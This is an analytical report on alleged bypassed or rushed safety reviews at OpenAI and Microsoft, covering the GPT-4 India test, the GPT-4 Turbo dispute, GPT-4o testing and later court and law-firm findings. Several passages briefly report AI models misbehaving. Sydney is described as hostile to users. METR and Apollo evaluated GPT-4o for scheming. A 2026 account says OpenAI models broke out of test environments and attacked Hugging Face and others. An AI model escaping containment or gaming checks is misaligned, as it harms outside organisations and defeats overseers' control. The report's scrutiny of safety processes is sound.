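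Preventing the test may have been difficult, because Microsoft already had the model and there was no known technical lock on it. Once a developer has handed over a model, it depends on its partner to follow the agreed procedure. The DSB, which had a say over both companies' releases, existed for this situation. A developer can discipline its own staff for skipping a review, but OpenAI could only complain to Microsoft or threaten a partnership it relied on for money and computers.

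The companies extended their partnership in January 2023, so OpenAI's executives were presumably negotiating with Microsoft at about the time of the breach, which would have made complaining awkward. This might explain why the matter was "ignored", if it was, but it is a guess about motive.

Microsoft's role also made it more important to inform OpenAI's nonprofit directors. They had no authority over Microsoft's staff, but they could have told Altman to demand an explanation or to make a stronger review procedure a condition of the new deal. January 2023 would have been a good time to do so. A director who first heard of the test from an employee in a corridor was in a poor position to insist on either step.

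### Does a harmless lapse matter?

Campbell said the test mattered because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably". Her argument applies even if GPT-4 was not dangerous, because reviewing low-risk models builds the habit, so that people will not treat the review as optional when the stakes are high.

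One objection is that people take more care when the risk seems greater, so the India test shows little about how Microsoft's staff would treat a model that frightened them. A driver who rolls through a stop sign on an empty road at night may still stop every time outside a school. Microsoft's staff might likewise have put a better chatbot that seemed harmless into an existing trial without much thought, yet have waited for approval of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

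This would be a good objection if the people running the test had known that the model was safe. GPT-4 had finished training only that August, and OpenAI was still fine-tuning and testing it. Microsoft may have done its own assessment before the India test, but the general confidence that GPT-4 could not do much damage came largely from later testing and years of public use. Campbell, speaking in 2026, had that knowledge. The companies had also decided in advance that models above their threshold, including GPT-4, needed a formal review instead of an informal judgement that the risk looked small.

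The test also had some downsides. After Roose's conversation, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that problems like these would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reasonable argument for limited trials with real users, but only if someone reads the complaints. Gupta's post described Sydney's hostility more than two months before the February launch, yet Parakhin still believed after the launch that there had been no such feedback. It is unclear whether a DSB review would have helped, because the board's published remit emphasised dangerous capabilities rather than rudeness, but the board might at least have asked who was monitoring the trial. thezvi argues that the India test had permanent effects, because the idea of Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. However, most of the text about Sydney presumably dates from the widely publicised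 launch, so little of this effect can be blamed on the India test.

The objection is stronger against Saunders and Kokotajlo, who made a stronger claim than Campbell. They wrote that incidents like this one had caused no catastrophe "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built", and not because companies had processes that could handle such systems. They may be right, but one missed review is weak evidence about how companies would handle a truly dangerous model, since this was the first model to need a review, the rule was vaguely worded, and new procedures often fail the first time.

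Campbell's narrower argument depends mostly on how the companies responded to the breach. If the DSB had demanded an explanation and Microsoft had changed its release process, staff at both companies would have learned that the rule was serious, and the lapse might even have strengthened it. If everyone ignored the breach, as Hilton seems to say, staff would have learned that they could skip the DSB without consequences. Microsoft says GPT-4 went through the review at some point, so the companies did not abandon the process. Neither company has described any consequence for the people who ran the India test. If staff did conclude that they could safely skip the board, somebody would probably try it again with a later model.

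## Was GPT-4 Turbo meant to skip the safety board?

Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, came close to missing its DSB review in 2023, according to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. OpenAI announced the model, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, that November. Murati has testified that Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had exempted it, and that she sent it to the DSB anyway. It is unclear whether he misled her on purpose, and how much the directors who dismissed him knew about the episode.

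### Murati's testimony

The jury in Musk's lawsuit watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. A lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, and she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026).

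After speaking to Altman, Murati checked his account with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, and found that the two men's accounts did not match. She then made sure that the DSB got the model. News reports of her testimony call it "a new AI model". The name "Turbo" comes from a deposition by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in which a lawyer called the same dispute "the Turbo matter".

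She was in a good position to know all this. She spoke to both men herself, and she managed OpenAI's engineering, research, product and safety teams, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Someone in that job could submit a model to the panel and would know whether the panel had received it.

She also had reasons to resent Altman. She told the court that he had undermined her and was "not always" honest, and she now runs a competing AI company. But a witness who only wanted to hurt him would have had little reason to add that the model went to the DSB after all, the detail that helps him most. She didn't always side with the safety staff either. When Jan Leike complained that his team was not getting the computing power OpenAI had promised, Murati told him to stop pressing the point, according to a New Yorker passage that thezvi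 quotes.

Musk's lawsuit can't have prompted Murati's story either, because she gave Sutskever screenshots about the dispute before the nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and Musk first sued in February 2024 (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

### Did OpenAI release the model without a review?

On 7 May, the day after the jury watched Murati's testimony, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, put a harsher version of events to an expert witness. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo contends that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Murati's testimony supports the claim about the false statement but contradicts the claim that there was no review.

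Murati's version deserves more weight than Molo's, because a lawyer's contention is not evidence and no witness is reported to have said that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Sutskever, who wrote the memo accusing Altman of lying about the matter, testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. The summary of Molo's contention may also be imprecise. It misnames the model as "ChatGPT-4 Turbo", and Molo may have said something closer to what Murati described.

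Molo and Murati could both be right if OpenAI released the model while the DSB was still considering it, but a late review would still be a bypass. In her reported testimony, Murati said that she sent the model to the DSB, but not when she sent it or what the DSB decided. The date of the DSB's decision would settle the matter. Nothing public suggests that the decision came after the release, so the evidence favours an attempted exemption that failed.

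It failed because Murati asked Kwon. The DSB reviewed the files that staff prepared for it, so its members could easily have been unaware of a model that nobody submitted. Microsoft's members would probably have noticed GPT-4 Turbo at its public launch, too late for a review before release. If Altman had said the same thing to a product manager with a launch date to meet, the manager might well have taken the chief executive's word for it.

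### The case for a misunderstanding

The rule was vague enough for people to disagree in good faith about whether an upgraded model needed a new review. GPT-4 Turbo was in one sense GPT-4 made cheaper to run, but it could take in much longer documents and had more recent training data, so a safety researcher might reasonably have wanted to test it again. Asking a lawyer was also sensible, since OpenAI had agreed on the procedure with another company.

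Altman and Kwon seem to have talked about it. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever, she asked whether Kwon had in fact been disturbed by "his discussions with Sam about this". Kwon might have told Altman that the rules arguably didn't require a review, and Altman might have passed this on as a decision. Kwon might also have been more cautious when Murati asked him than he had been with Altman, his boss.

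Altman may instead have been reporting a different lawyer's advice. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon was still general counsel at the time, and Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. If someone else was running the legal department by then, Kwon might not have known what it had told Altman. But another lawyer's advice would not explain the mismatch if Altman named Kwon. Murati's reported testimony refers to the legal department, while the relevant section of Sutskever's memo is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

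Murati's "no" does not settle whether Altman lied, because people say that someone "wasn't telling the truth" both when he lies and when he is wrong. She could tell that the two accounts differed, but she had no direct way of knowing what Altman believed Kwon had said.

The main argument against a misunderstanding is that Altman has faced similar accusations before and since. By Hagey's account, he had already overstated to the nonprofit board how many GPT-4 features the DSB had approved. The New Yorker, in a passage quoted by thezvi, describes another case, in early 2024, when employees learned from the press about Altman's plan for a vast chip-making venture. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike messaged him, urging him not to falsely suggest that they had approved it. Murati had a more general concern about Altman "saying one thing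 to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026).

One garbled conversation with a lawyer is plausible, but several are less so when every mistake makes a check look complete or unnecessary. But the reported mistakes are a biased sample. If Altman had once wrongly told Murati that a model *did* need a review, the result would have been some unnecessary paperwork, and she would have had little reason to take a screenshot. The earlier and later accusations make a deliberate lie more plausible than Murati's testimony alone does, but there is still a serious possibility that Altman was busy and heard what he wanted to hear.

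Neither Altman nor Kwon seems to have replied publicly to this claim. Eddy's questions give some idea of how OpenAI might answer it. She asked Sutskever if he knew whether the model had gone through the DSB, and whether Altman had "supported or opposed" this. If Altman supported a review all along, it is hard to see why he would have told Murati that the lawyers had ruled it unnecessary. But he may have readily accepted a review once she raised the matter, which would count in his favour. Kwon could clear up more of this than anyone except Altman, because he knows what he told Altman and Murati.

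### How the claim reached the directors

In 2023 Sutskever sent the board's independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, a 52-page memo that accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". The directors had asked for the memo after discussing his concerns with him. When he testified about it on 1 October 2025, he recalled that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his conduct "disappear". Sutskever wanted the directors to dismiss Altman and had been considering this for at least a year.

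Murati passed the claim about GPT-4 Turbo to Sutskever, who passed it to the directors. Murati had heard Altman's statement and Kwon's answer herself, but Sutskever had heard neither. He testified that all the screenshots in that section of the memo came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon about the matter. When asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he replied, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He explained that he had thought he knew at the time, but only through secondhand knowledge.

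The directors were a step further than Sutskever from the original conversations, unless the screenshots showed those conversations directly. thezvi describes the material Sutskever assembled as Slack messages. If these included Kwon telling Murati that he had never exempted the model, the directors had his own words. They had only Murati's account if the messages just showed her describing the conversation, and it reached them through Sutskever, who believed her. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said, explaining why he had not checked a different claim in the memo.

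That other claim was that Greg Brockman had essentially been fired from Stripe, a payments company. Murati had told Sutskever this, and he did not check it with Brockman. The memo also said that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. The Turbo claim was stronger than the Y Combinator one because Murati was reporting her own conversations.

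Murati says she sent GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB, but Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through it. He may have known in 2023 and forgotten. If he didn't know when he wrote the memo, the directors could have read that Altman lied about a safety review without learning that the review had gone ahead. They would then have had good reason to fear that OpenAI had released, or was about to release, an unreviewed model.

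Retellings often contain errors like this, even when the original is sworn testimony. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. Khaleej Times reports that she said this about Altman, which fits the rest of her evidence much better.

The directors could have asked Kwon or requested the DSB's record, as Toner had asked for documentation in winter 2022, and perhaps they did. Sutskever said his memo had suggested that they talk to certain people, including two named colleagues, but he did not know whether they had done so. The need for secrecy was an obstacle, because Kwon worked for Altman and might have told him about the inquiry. But when Eddy asked Sutskever why he himself had not spoken to various people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him, rather than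 citing secrecy.

The memo's readers were also inclined to believe it. According to Semafor, some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted. Toner already thought he had overstated the DSB's approvals once, so a claim that he had invented an exemption would have sounded familiar. Her experience was a legitimate reason to take the new claim seriously, but it may also have made a phone call to check the details seem less necessary.

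Sutskever has not withdrawn the accusation. Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that secondhand knowledge should invite further investigation. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which may have given him some reason to soften his testimony. But his main concession, that he had never spoken to Kwon, fits with everything else known about how he put the memo together.

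### Would it matter if the model was safe?

Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer argued that OpenAI's board should not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without review and falsely told others that none was required. He said this was true even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

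Molo asked Schizer a hypothetical question that assumed Altman had done both things. It was not Schizer's job to decide whether Altman had, and he did not find that Altman released an unreviewed model. Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption that the model went out unreviewed, so Schizer's opinion does not apply to the episode as she described it.

Part of his reasoning still applies. Suppose a hospital's chief executive tells the head pharmacist that the lawyers have waived an audit of the controlled drugs. The pharmacist rings the lawyers, who deny it, and the audit finds no drugs missing. The hospital's board would still want to know why the chief executive said it, because next time the pharmacist might not ring. The clean audit would not help the board tell whether he had misheard a lawyer or made it up. The board might tell him to get legal advice in writing if he had misheard,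 but many boards would consider dismissing him if he had made it up.

Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, objected in cross-examination that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need that knowledge to assess a nonprofit board's responsibilities. He was right on the question of Altman's honesty, since inventing legal advice is wrong in any organisation. But technical knowledge would help in deciding whether GPT-4 Turbo differed enough from GPT-4 to need a new review, and therefore whether Altman's alleged mistake was reasonable.

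Murati had more direct knowledge of the episode than any director. She told the court that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed board members for a fuller justification of his dismissal, Khaleej Times reported. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo had come from her, but she could have believed both that Altman had misled her and that removing him so abruptly would wreck the company, which she said was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

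She also described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". The heading in Sutskever's memo has a similar emphasis, accusing Altman of lying to Murati, not of endangering anyone. Both apparently saw the Turbo dispute mainly as evidence about whether colleagues could trust what Altman told them. Musk's lawyers used it similarly. Molo returned to Altman's credibility in his closing argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, but the jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

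## Were some reviews held but too hurried to matter?

Murati says she got GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB, but sending a model to reviewers achieves little if they have no time to find a problem or no power to act on one. OpenAI staff made roughly this complaint about GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text. They accept that the company tested GPT-4o before launching it on 13 May 2024, but question whether the tests could have changed anything.

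### A week of testing for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, a new protocol for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in the article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers compressed the work into a single week despite employees' complaints. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said that the leaders "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and that "we basically failed at the process".

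That October, Fortune published a harsher account, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). A source said that the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI wanted to launch before Google, which planned to present its own AI features on 14 May. OpenAI denies this and says only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

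The early party invitation is the most quotable detail, but it is weak evidence. A school can harmlessly book a band for its opening day before the fire inspection, if the head would cancel the band after a failed inspection. Many of the employees also expected GPT-4o to pass, which makes the early invitation less strange.

OpenAI's defence came mostly from a member of its preparedness team, who also spoke to the Post anonymously. He said a week was enough to complete the tests because the team had prepared. A few weeks before the launch they began "dry runs", and they had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had warned Murati and other leaders that time would be tight, and they had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey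 Held, the company's spokeswoman, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

But the representative called the timing "squeezed", said it was "just not the best way to do it", and recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff, and said the company would allow more time in future. These concessions are better evidence of haste than the anonymous complaints, because both speakers were defending the company. The representative also said the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. That seems worse than the long hours, because tired testers can still run a rehearsed test properly, but advisers can't work out in advance what to make of new results.

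### Telling a fast review from an empty one

A review can be quick and still work. A preflight checklist takes pilots only minutes, but it works because somebody wrote it in advance and a serious fault keeps the plane on the ground. To judge whether a review of an AI model was empty, it helps to ask whether testers had the version users would get, whether the company had decided beforehand what result would stop the launch, and whether such a result could actually have stopped it.

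The GPT-4o review did fairly well at testing the finished model. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published nearly three months after the launch, that it had run evaluations throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The preparedness representative's plan to have "all systems go the moment we have the model" also suggests that his team was waiting for the finished version. Waiting may partly explain why they had so little time, because when the launch date is fixed, every delay in development shortens the testing.

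OpenAI may not have finished its safety testing before the launch. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the testing had not been entirely concluded or verified by then, although the safety team's preliminary assessment was that the model was safe. According to the system card, some work continued after the launch. Outside testers kept probing versions of the model until late June, and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo Research, did their assessments only after the launch.

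Much of the later work is easy to defend because the outside testing mainly concerned GPT-4o's voice feature, which OpenAI held back when it released the model in May with text output only. One study of whether the voice could sway people's political opinions questioned participants again a week later, so it could not have fitted into a one-week review. This defence doesn't apply to the work by METR and Apollo, which examined the model's general ability to act on its own and its capacity for scheming, in which a model games the checks on its behaviour to achieve a goal. Neither found much to worry about, but if they had, the model would already have been public.

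OpenAI had also set a threshold for stopping a release. The framework scored models on cybersecurity, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on persuasion and on autonomy. If a model scored "high" on any of these, OpenAI would not release it until safeguards brought the score down to "medium". GPT-4o scored "low" on everything except persuasion, where it scored borderline "medium". OpenAI had compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics, and the AI was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons but not overall.

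The most serious allegation about the launch also concerns this score. According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher discovered afterwards that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the persuasion threshold, and told colleagues that the risk might be "high". If the researcher was right, OpenAI had released a model that it should have withheld under its own rule. OpenAI replied that a flaw in the later tests caused the higher ratings. Either explanation could be true, and we would need the design and results of those tests to decide. OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This argument is weaker, because people are unlikely to report that a chatbot has talked them into a false belief.

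The dispute shows that a threshold set in advance constrains a company only if the company has also settled how to measure the risk. Otherwise people who dislike a result can dispute the method, though sometimes the method really is bad. The company can also change the threshold later. Persuasion was the only risk on which GPT-4o had come close to a concerning result. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reported that in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tests for before a release, and said it would deal with such misuse through its research into influence campaigns and through tighter licensing.

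It is harder to say whether a bad result could have delayed the launch. Murati's refusal to move the date suggests it couldn't, but she was answering a request for more time, and she might have responded differently to an alarming finding. The fallback plan is the best evidence that the tests mattered. If testers had found on the fifth day that GPT-4o gave real help with making a nerve agent, OpenAI could have swapped in the earlier version and kept its slot ahead of Google. Executives would have had much less reason to fight the finding than if it had meant cancelling the event.

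However, the plan could not have helped with any problem found after 13 May, and it relied on the Safety Advisory Group noticing a problem in the little time it had. OpenAI's leaders never had to use the plan, so nobody knows whether they would have. On this evidence, the hurried review of GPT-4o could probably still have changed which model OpenAI launched, though perhaps not the launch date.

OpenAI's next big launch, the reasoning and mathematics model o1, drew similar complaints when it was released on 12 September 2024, about two months after Held promised more time. A source told Fortune that some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough to release, and that Altman wanted it out quickly to impress investors. The source also said that the team responsible for making its answers safer and more helpful was still refining it weeks after the launch. That team normally finishes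 before a launch. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who sat on the board's safety committee, replied that the release had shown "rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations". Part of the complaint was about quality, since many of Murati's teams thought o1 wasn't really a product yet, which doesn't necessarily mean it was dangerous. But the more a company changes a model after release, the less accurately the earlier test results describe it.

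### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* claimed a trend toward shorter testing, whereas earlier complaints had concerned single launches. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days for its newest models, including o3, the successor to o1. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A current tester called this "reckless" and said it was a time to be "more cautious, not less".

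Eight people spoke to the newspaper, which is more sources than most of the claims about OpenAI have. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes them as staff or outside testers who had only days to do their own testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) calls them "people familiar with the matter", some of whom may not have done any testing. The difference matters a little, because a tester knows how long he had but may not know how long others had. A former employee told the publication Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", which made it hard to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it.

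The comparison between six months and a few days may also be less fair than it looks. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training, so "six months" may cover nearly all of that time, with many groups testing in turn, while "days" may describe one group's access to one version. OpenAI had also automated many of its tests since 2022, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight, but they are less good at producing questions that nobody has asked before. The best reason to think that the number of days matters in itself is Jikguard's report that some of GPT-4's dangers came to light only after two months of testing.

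The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two more specific charges from the newspaper's sources. One was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI had disclosed the practice in at least one case, since its *o3-mini System Card* lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions it evaluated. Whether testing a checkpoint was good enough depends on what changed afterwards. A small adjustment to the model's tone would hardly affect its knowledge of chemistry, but another round of training might.

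The other charge concerned fine-tuning, or extra training for a particular purpose. An ordinary model may refuse to discuss how to grow a pathogen, so a tester learns little about what it can do. OpenAI had therefore committed to testing fine-tuned versions, which show what a determined misuser might get out of the model. It did this for GPT-4o, training a research version to answer risky biological questions. But according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

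If this criticism is right, it is more serious than the one about the shorter schedule, because extra weeks would not help testers who never ran the test most likely to reveal a dangerous ability. OpenAI answered that nobody had standardised these procedures, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests were necessary. According to CyberScoop, he objected that OpenAI had backed away from the commitment and should say so more clearly.

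### GPT-4.1 and its missing system card

On 14 April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers without a system card, the document in which it usually describes a model's tests and risks. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). The following month, the company added that the model introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with it (*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*).

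The reason is plausible, and it resembles the case for exempting GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4.1 was faster and more efficient than GPT-4o and better at programming, but OpenAI already had stronger models. If those models had been through the full tests, a weaker model was unlikely to add a new catastrophic danger. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project disagreed, arguing that the performance gains made a safety report more important. His argument would be stronger if GPT-4.1 had been OpenAI's most capable model.

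A company can review a model without publishing a report. OpenAI later published safety scores for GPT-4.1, including 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and 0.96 on jailbreaks that people had written, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. So somebody tested the model at some point, but the scores don't show whether this was before the April release.

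Outsiders lost a way to check. SplxAI, a security company, ran its own tests with GPT-4.1 set up as a financial adviser under strict instructions, and found it three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow misuse. The firm got better results after spending four or five hours rewriting the instructions to follow OpenAI's recommendations. These results are useful to a bank that wants a chatbot, but they are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, the subject of OpenAI's framework.

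TechCrunch mentioned two earlier lapses that bear more directly on whether reviews covered the right model. In December 2024 OpenAI published a safety report with results for a different version from the one it released, and in early 2025 it launched its "deep research" model weeks before publishing the system card. Adler pointed out that system cards are voluntary and called them the industry's "main tool for transparency". Without a system card, outsiders can't assess a model using the questions raised about GPT-4o, because they don't know which version the testers had or what result would have stopped the release.

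### The promise of computing power

People often cite a broken promise about computing power as evidence that OpenAI skipped its safety checks. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Its new superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, was to do the main research. The company dissolved the team in May 2024.

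*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said that the team never got close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Four people later told the New Yorker, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that the real figure was between one and two per cent. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

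The 20 per cent and 2 per cent figures are not directly comparable. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Spread evenly over four years, it would come to 5 per cent a year of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. The New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's total computing power, which was presumably growing fast. If that total had reached two and a half times its July 2023 level, 2 per cent of it would equal 5 per cent of the original. OpenAI could also have argued that it had pledged the computing power to the problem and not to one team, or that it planned to provide most of it in the fourth year.

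But the company does not seem to have made these arguments. It did not respond to Kahn, and according to the New Yorker, Murati told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that OpenAI was not keeping it. The accounts make a good case that OpenAI broke its promise. But the promise was about resources for research, and no model's release depended on it. How much a company spends on this research does not determine whether it reviews the models it launches.

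### Warnings about testing in 2026

In the most recent insider account, the danger came from the testing itself. In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other organisations.

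This is better evidence than most of the earlier accounts of haste, because the reporters saw the messages, which the employees had written before anything went wrong. It also adds a written reply in which executives apparently treated the release date as fixed, so that the safety measures had to give way. For GPT-4o, only anonymous sources describe such an exchange. The evidence doesn't show that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the attack. The employees also reportedly didn't say how many days the testers had, so their account can't extend the Financial Times' comparison to the models of 2026.

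Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told The New York Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI has since said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The company admits that its new requirements slow releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work. The safety teams wanted a similar delay from Murati in May 2024.

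## What have investigations and the court established?

A law firm and a federal court have examined Altman's conduct, with far better access to documents and witnesses than any journalist had. Neither decided whether OpenAI or Microsoft had bypassed a safety review. The law firm's published findings are mainly about why the directors dismissed Altman, and the jury in Musk's lawsuit decided only whether he had sued in time.

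### The WilmerHale review

After Altman returned in November 2023, OpenAI's new board set up a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, to oversee a review of what had happened. In December, OpenAI (2023) announced that the committee had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

The committee asked WilmerHale to review the events surrounding Altman's dismissal and the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board. OpenAI says the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and others. The lawyers evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and some that they identified themselves. Those issues should have included the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever had raised it with the directors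 in his memo.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's investigation on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

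This finding concerns the directors' motives, and it could be correct whether or not the safety reviews took place. OpenAI's summary does not mention the DSB, the India test or GPT-4 Turbo.

Toner's later testimony fits the finding well. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she told the court there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal but a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because Toner says Altman was not candid about the company's safety processes, among other things.

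WilmerHale also criticised the old board for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. This makes it less likely that the directors had thoroughly checked Sutskever's claim about GPT-4 Turbo, though they could have made some checks.

### Only a summary

As soon as the summary came out, critics complained that OpenAI was keeping the full findings private and publishing only the parts that favoured Altman. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why it published only a summary. It said that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times but did not mention a longer written report, so it is unclear from the announcement whether one existed.

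OpenAI has mostly answered by citing the review's conclusions. Taylor told reporters in March 2024 that the review had found "a significant breakdown in trust between the prior board, and Sam and Greg" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*). He cited the review again that May in his reply to Toner's interview. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, described the board as trying to put a tumultuous period behind it, and a short summary suits that purpose better than a long report.

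A company may keep such a report private for ordinary reasons. Witnesses speak more freely to lawyers who won't publish what they say, and Musk had first sued OpenAI only the month before, so anything the company released could have become an exhibit. Still, if WilmerHale had concluded that Altman never misreported a safety approval, the committee would have had a strong incentive to say so in the summary. The omission is weak evidence that the lawyers either reached no view or reached a less flattering one. The phrase "did not mandate removal" is compatible with both, and also with a finding that Altman had done nothing wrong.

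The review wasn't fully independent of the people with a stake in it. The committee belonged to the board that took over when Altman came back, and a finding that he had lied about safety would have embarrassed that board. But WilmerHale had its own reputation to protect, and it found that the old board's public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board, accurately described the board's reasons. WilmerHale therefore accepted that the directors meant what they wrote, but did not say in the published summary whether they were right.

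When it announced the results, the board adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, added board committees and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline might have helped the employee who, in 2022, had to stop McCauley, a director, on her way out of a meeting to tell her about India.

### What Musk sued over

Musk's lawsuit made two main claims, "breach of charitable trust" and "unjust enrichment" (Myrow, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He alleged that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had used a charity's assets for something other than its mission and had unfairly profited from this, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, the for-profit company unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts.

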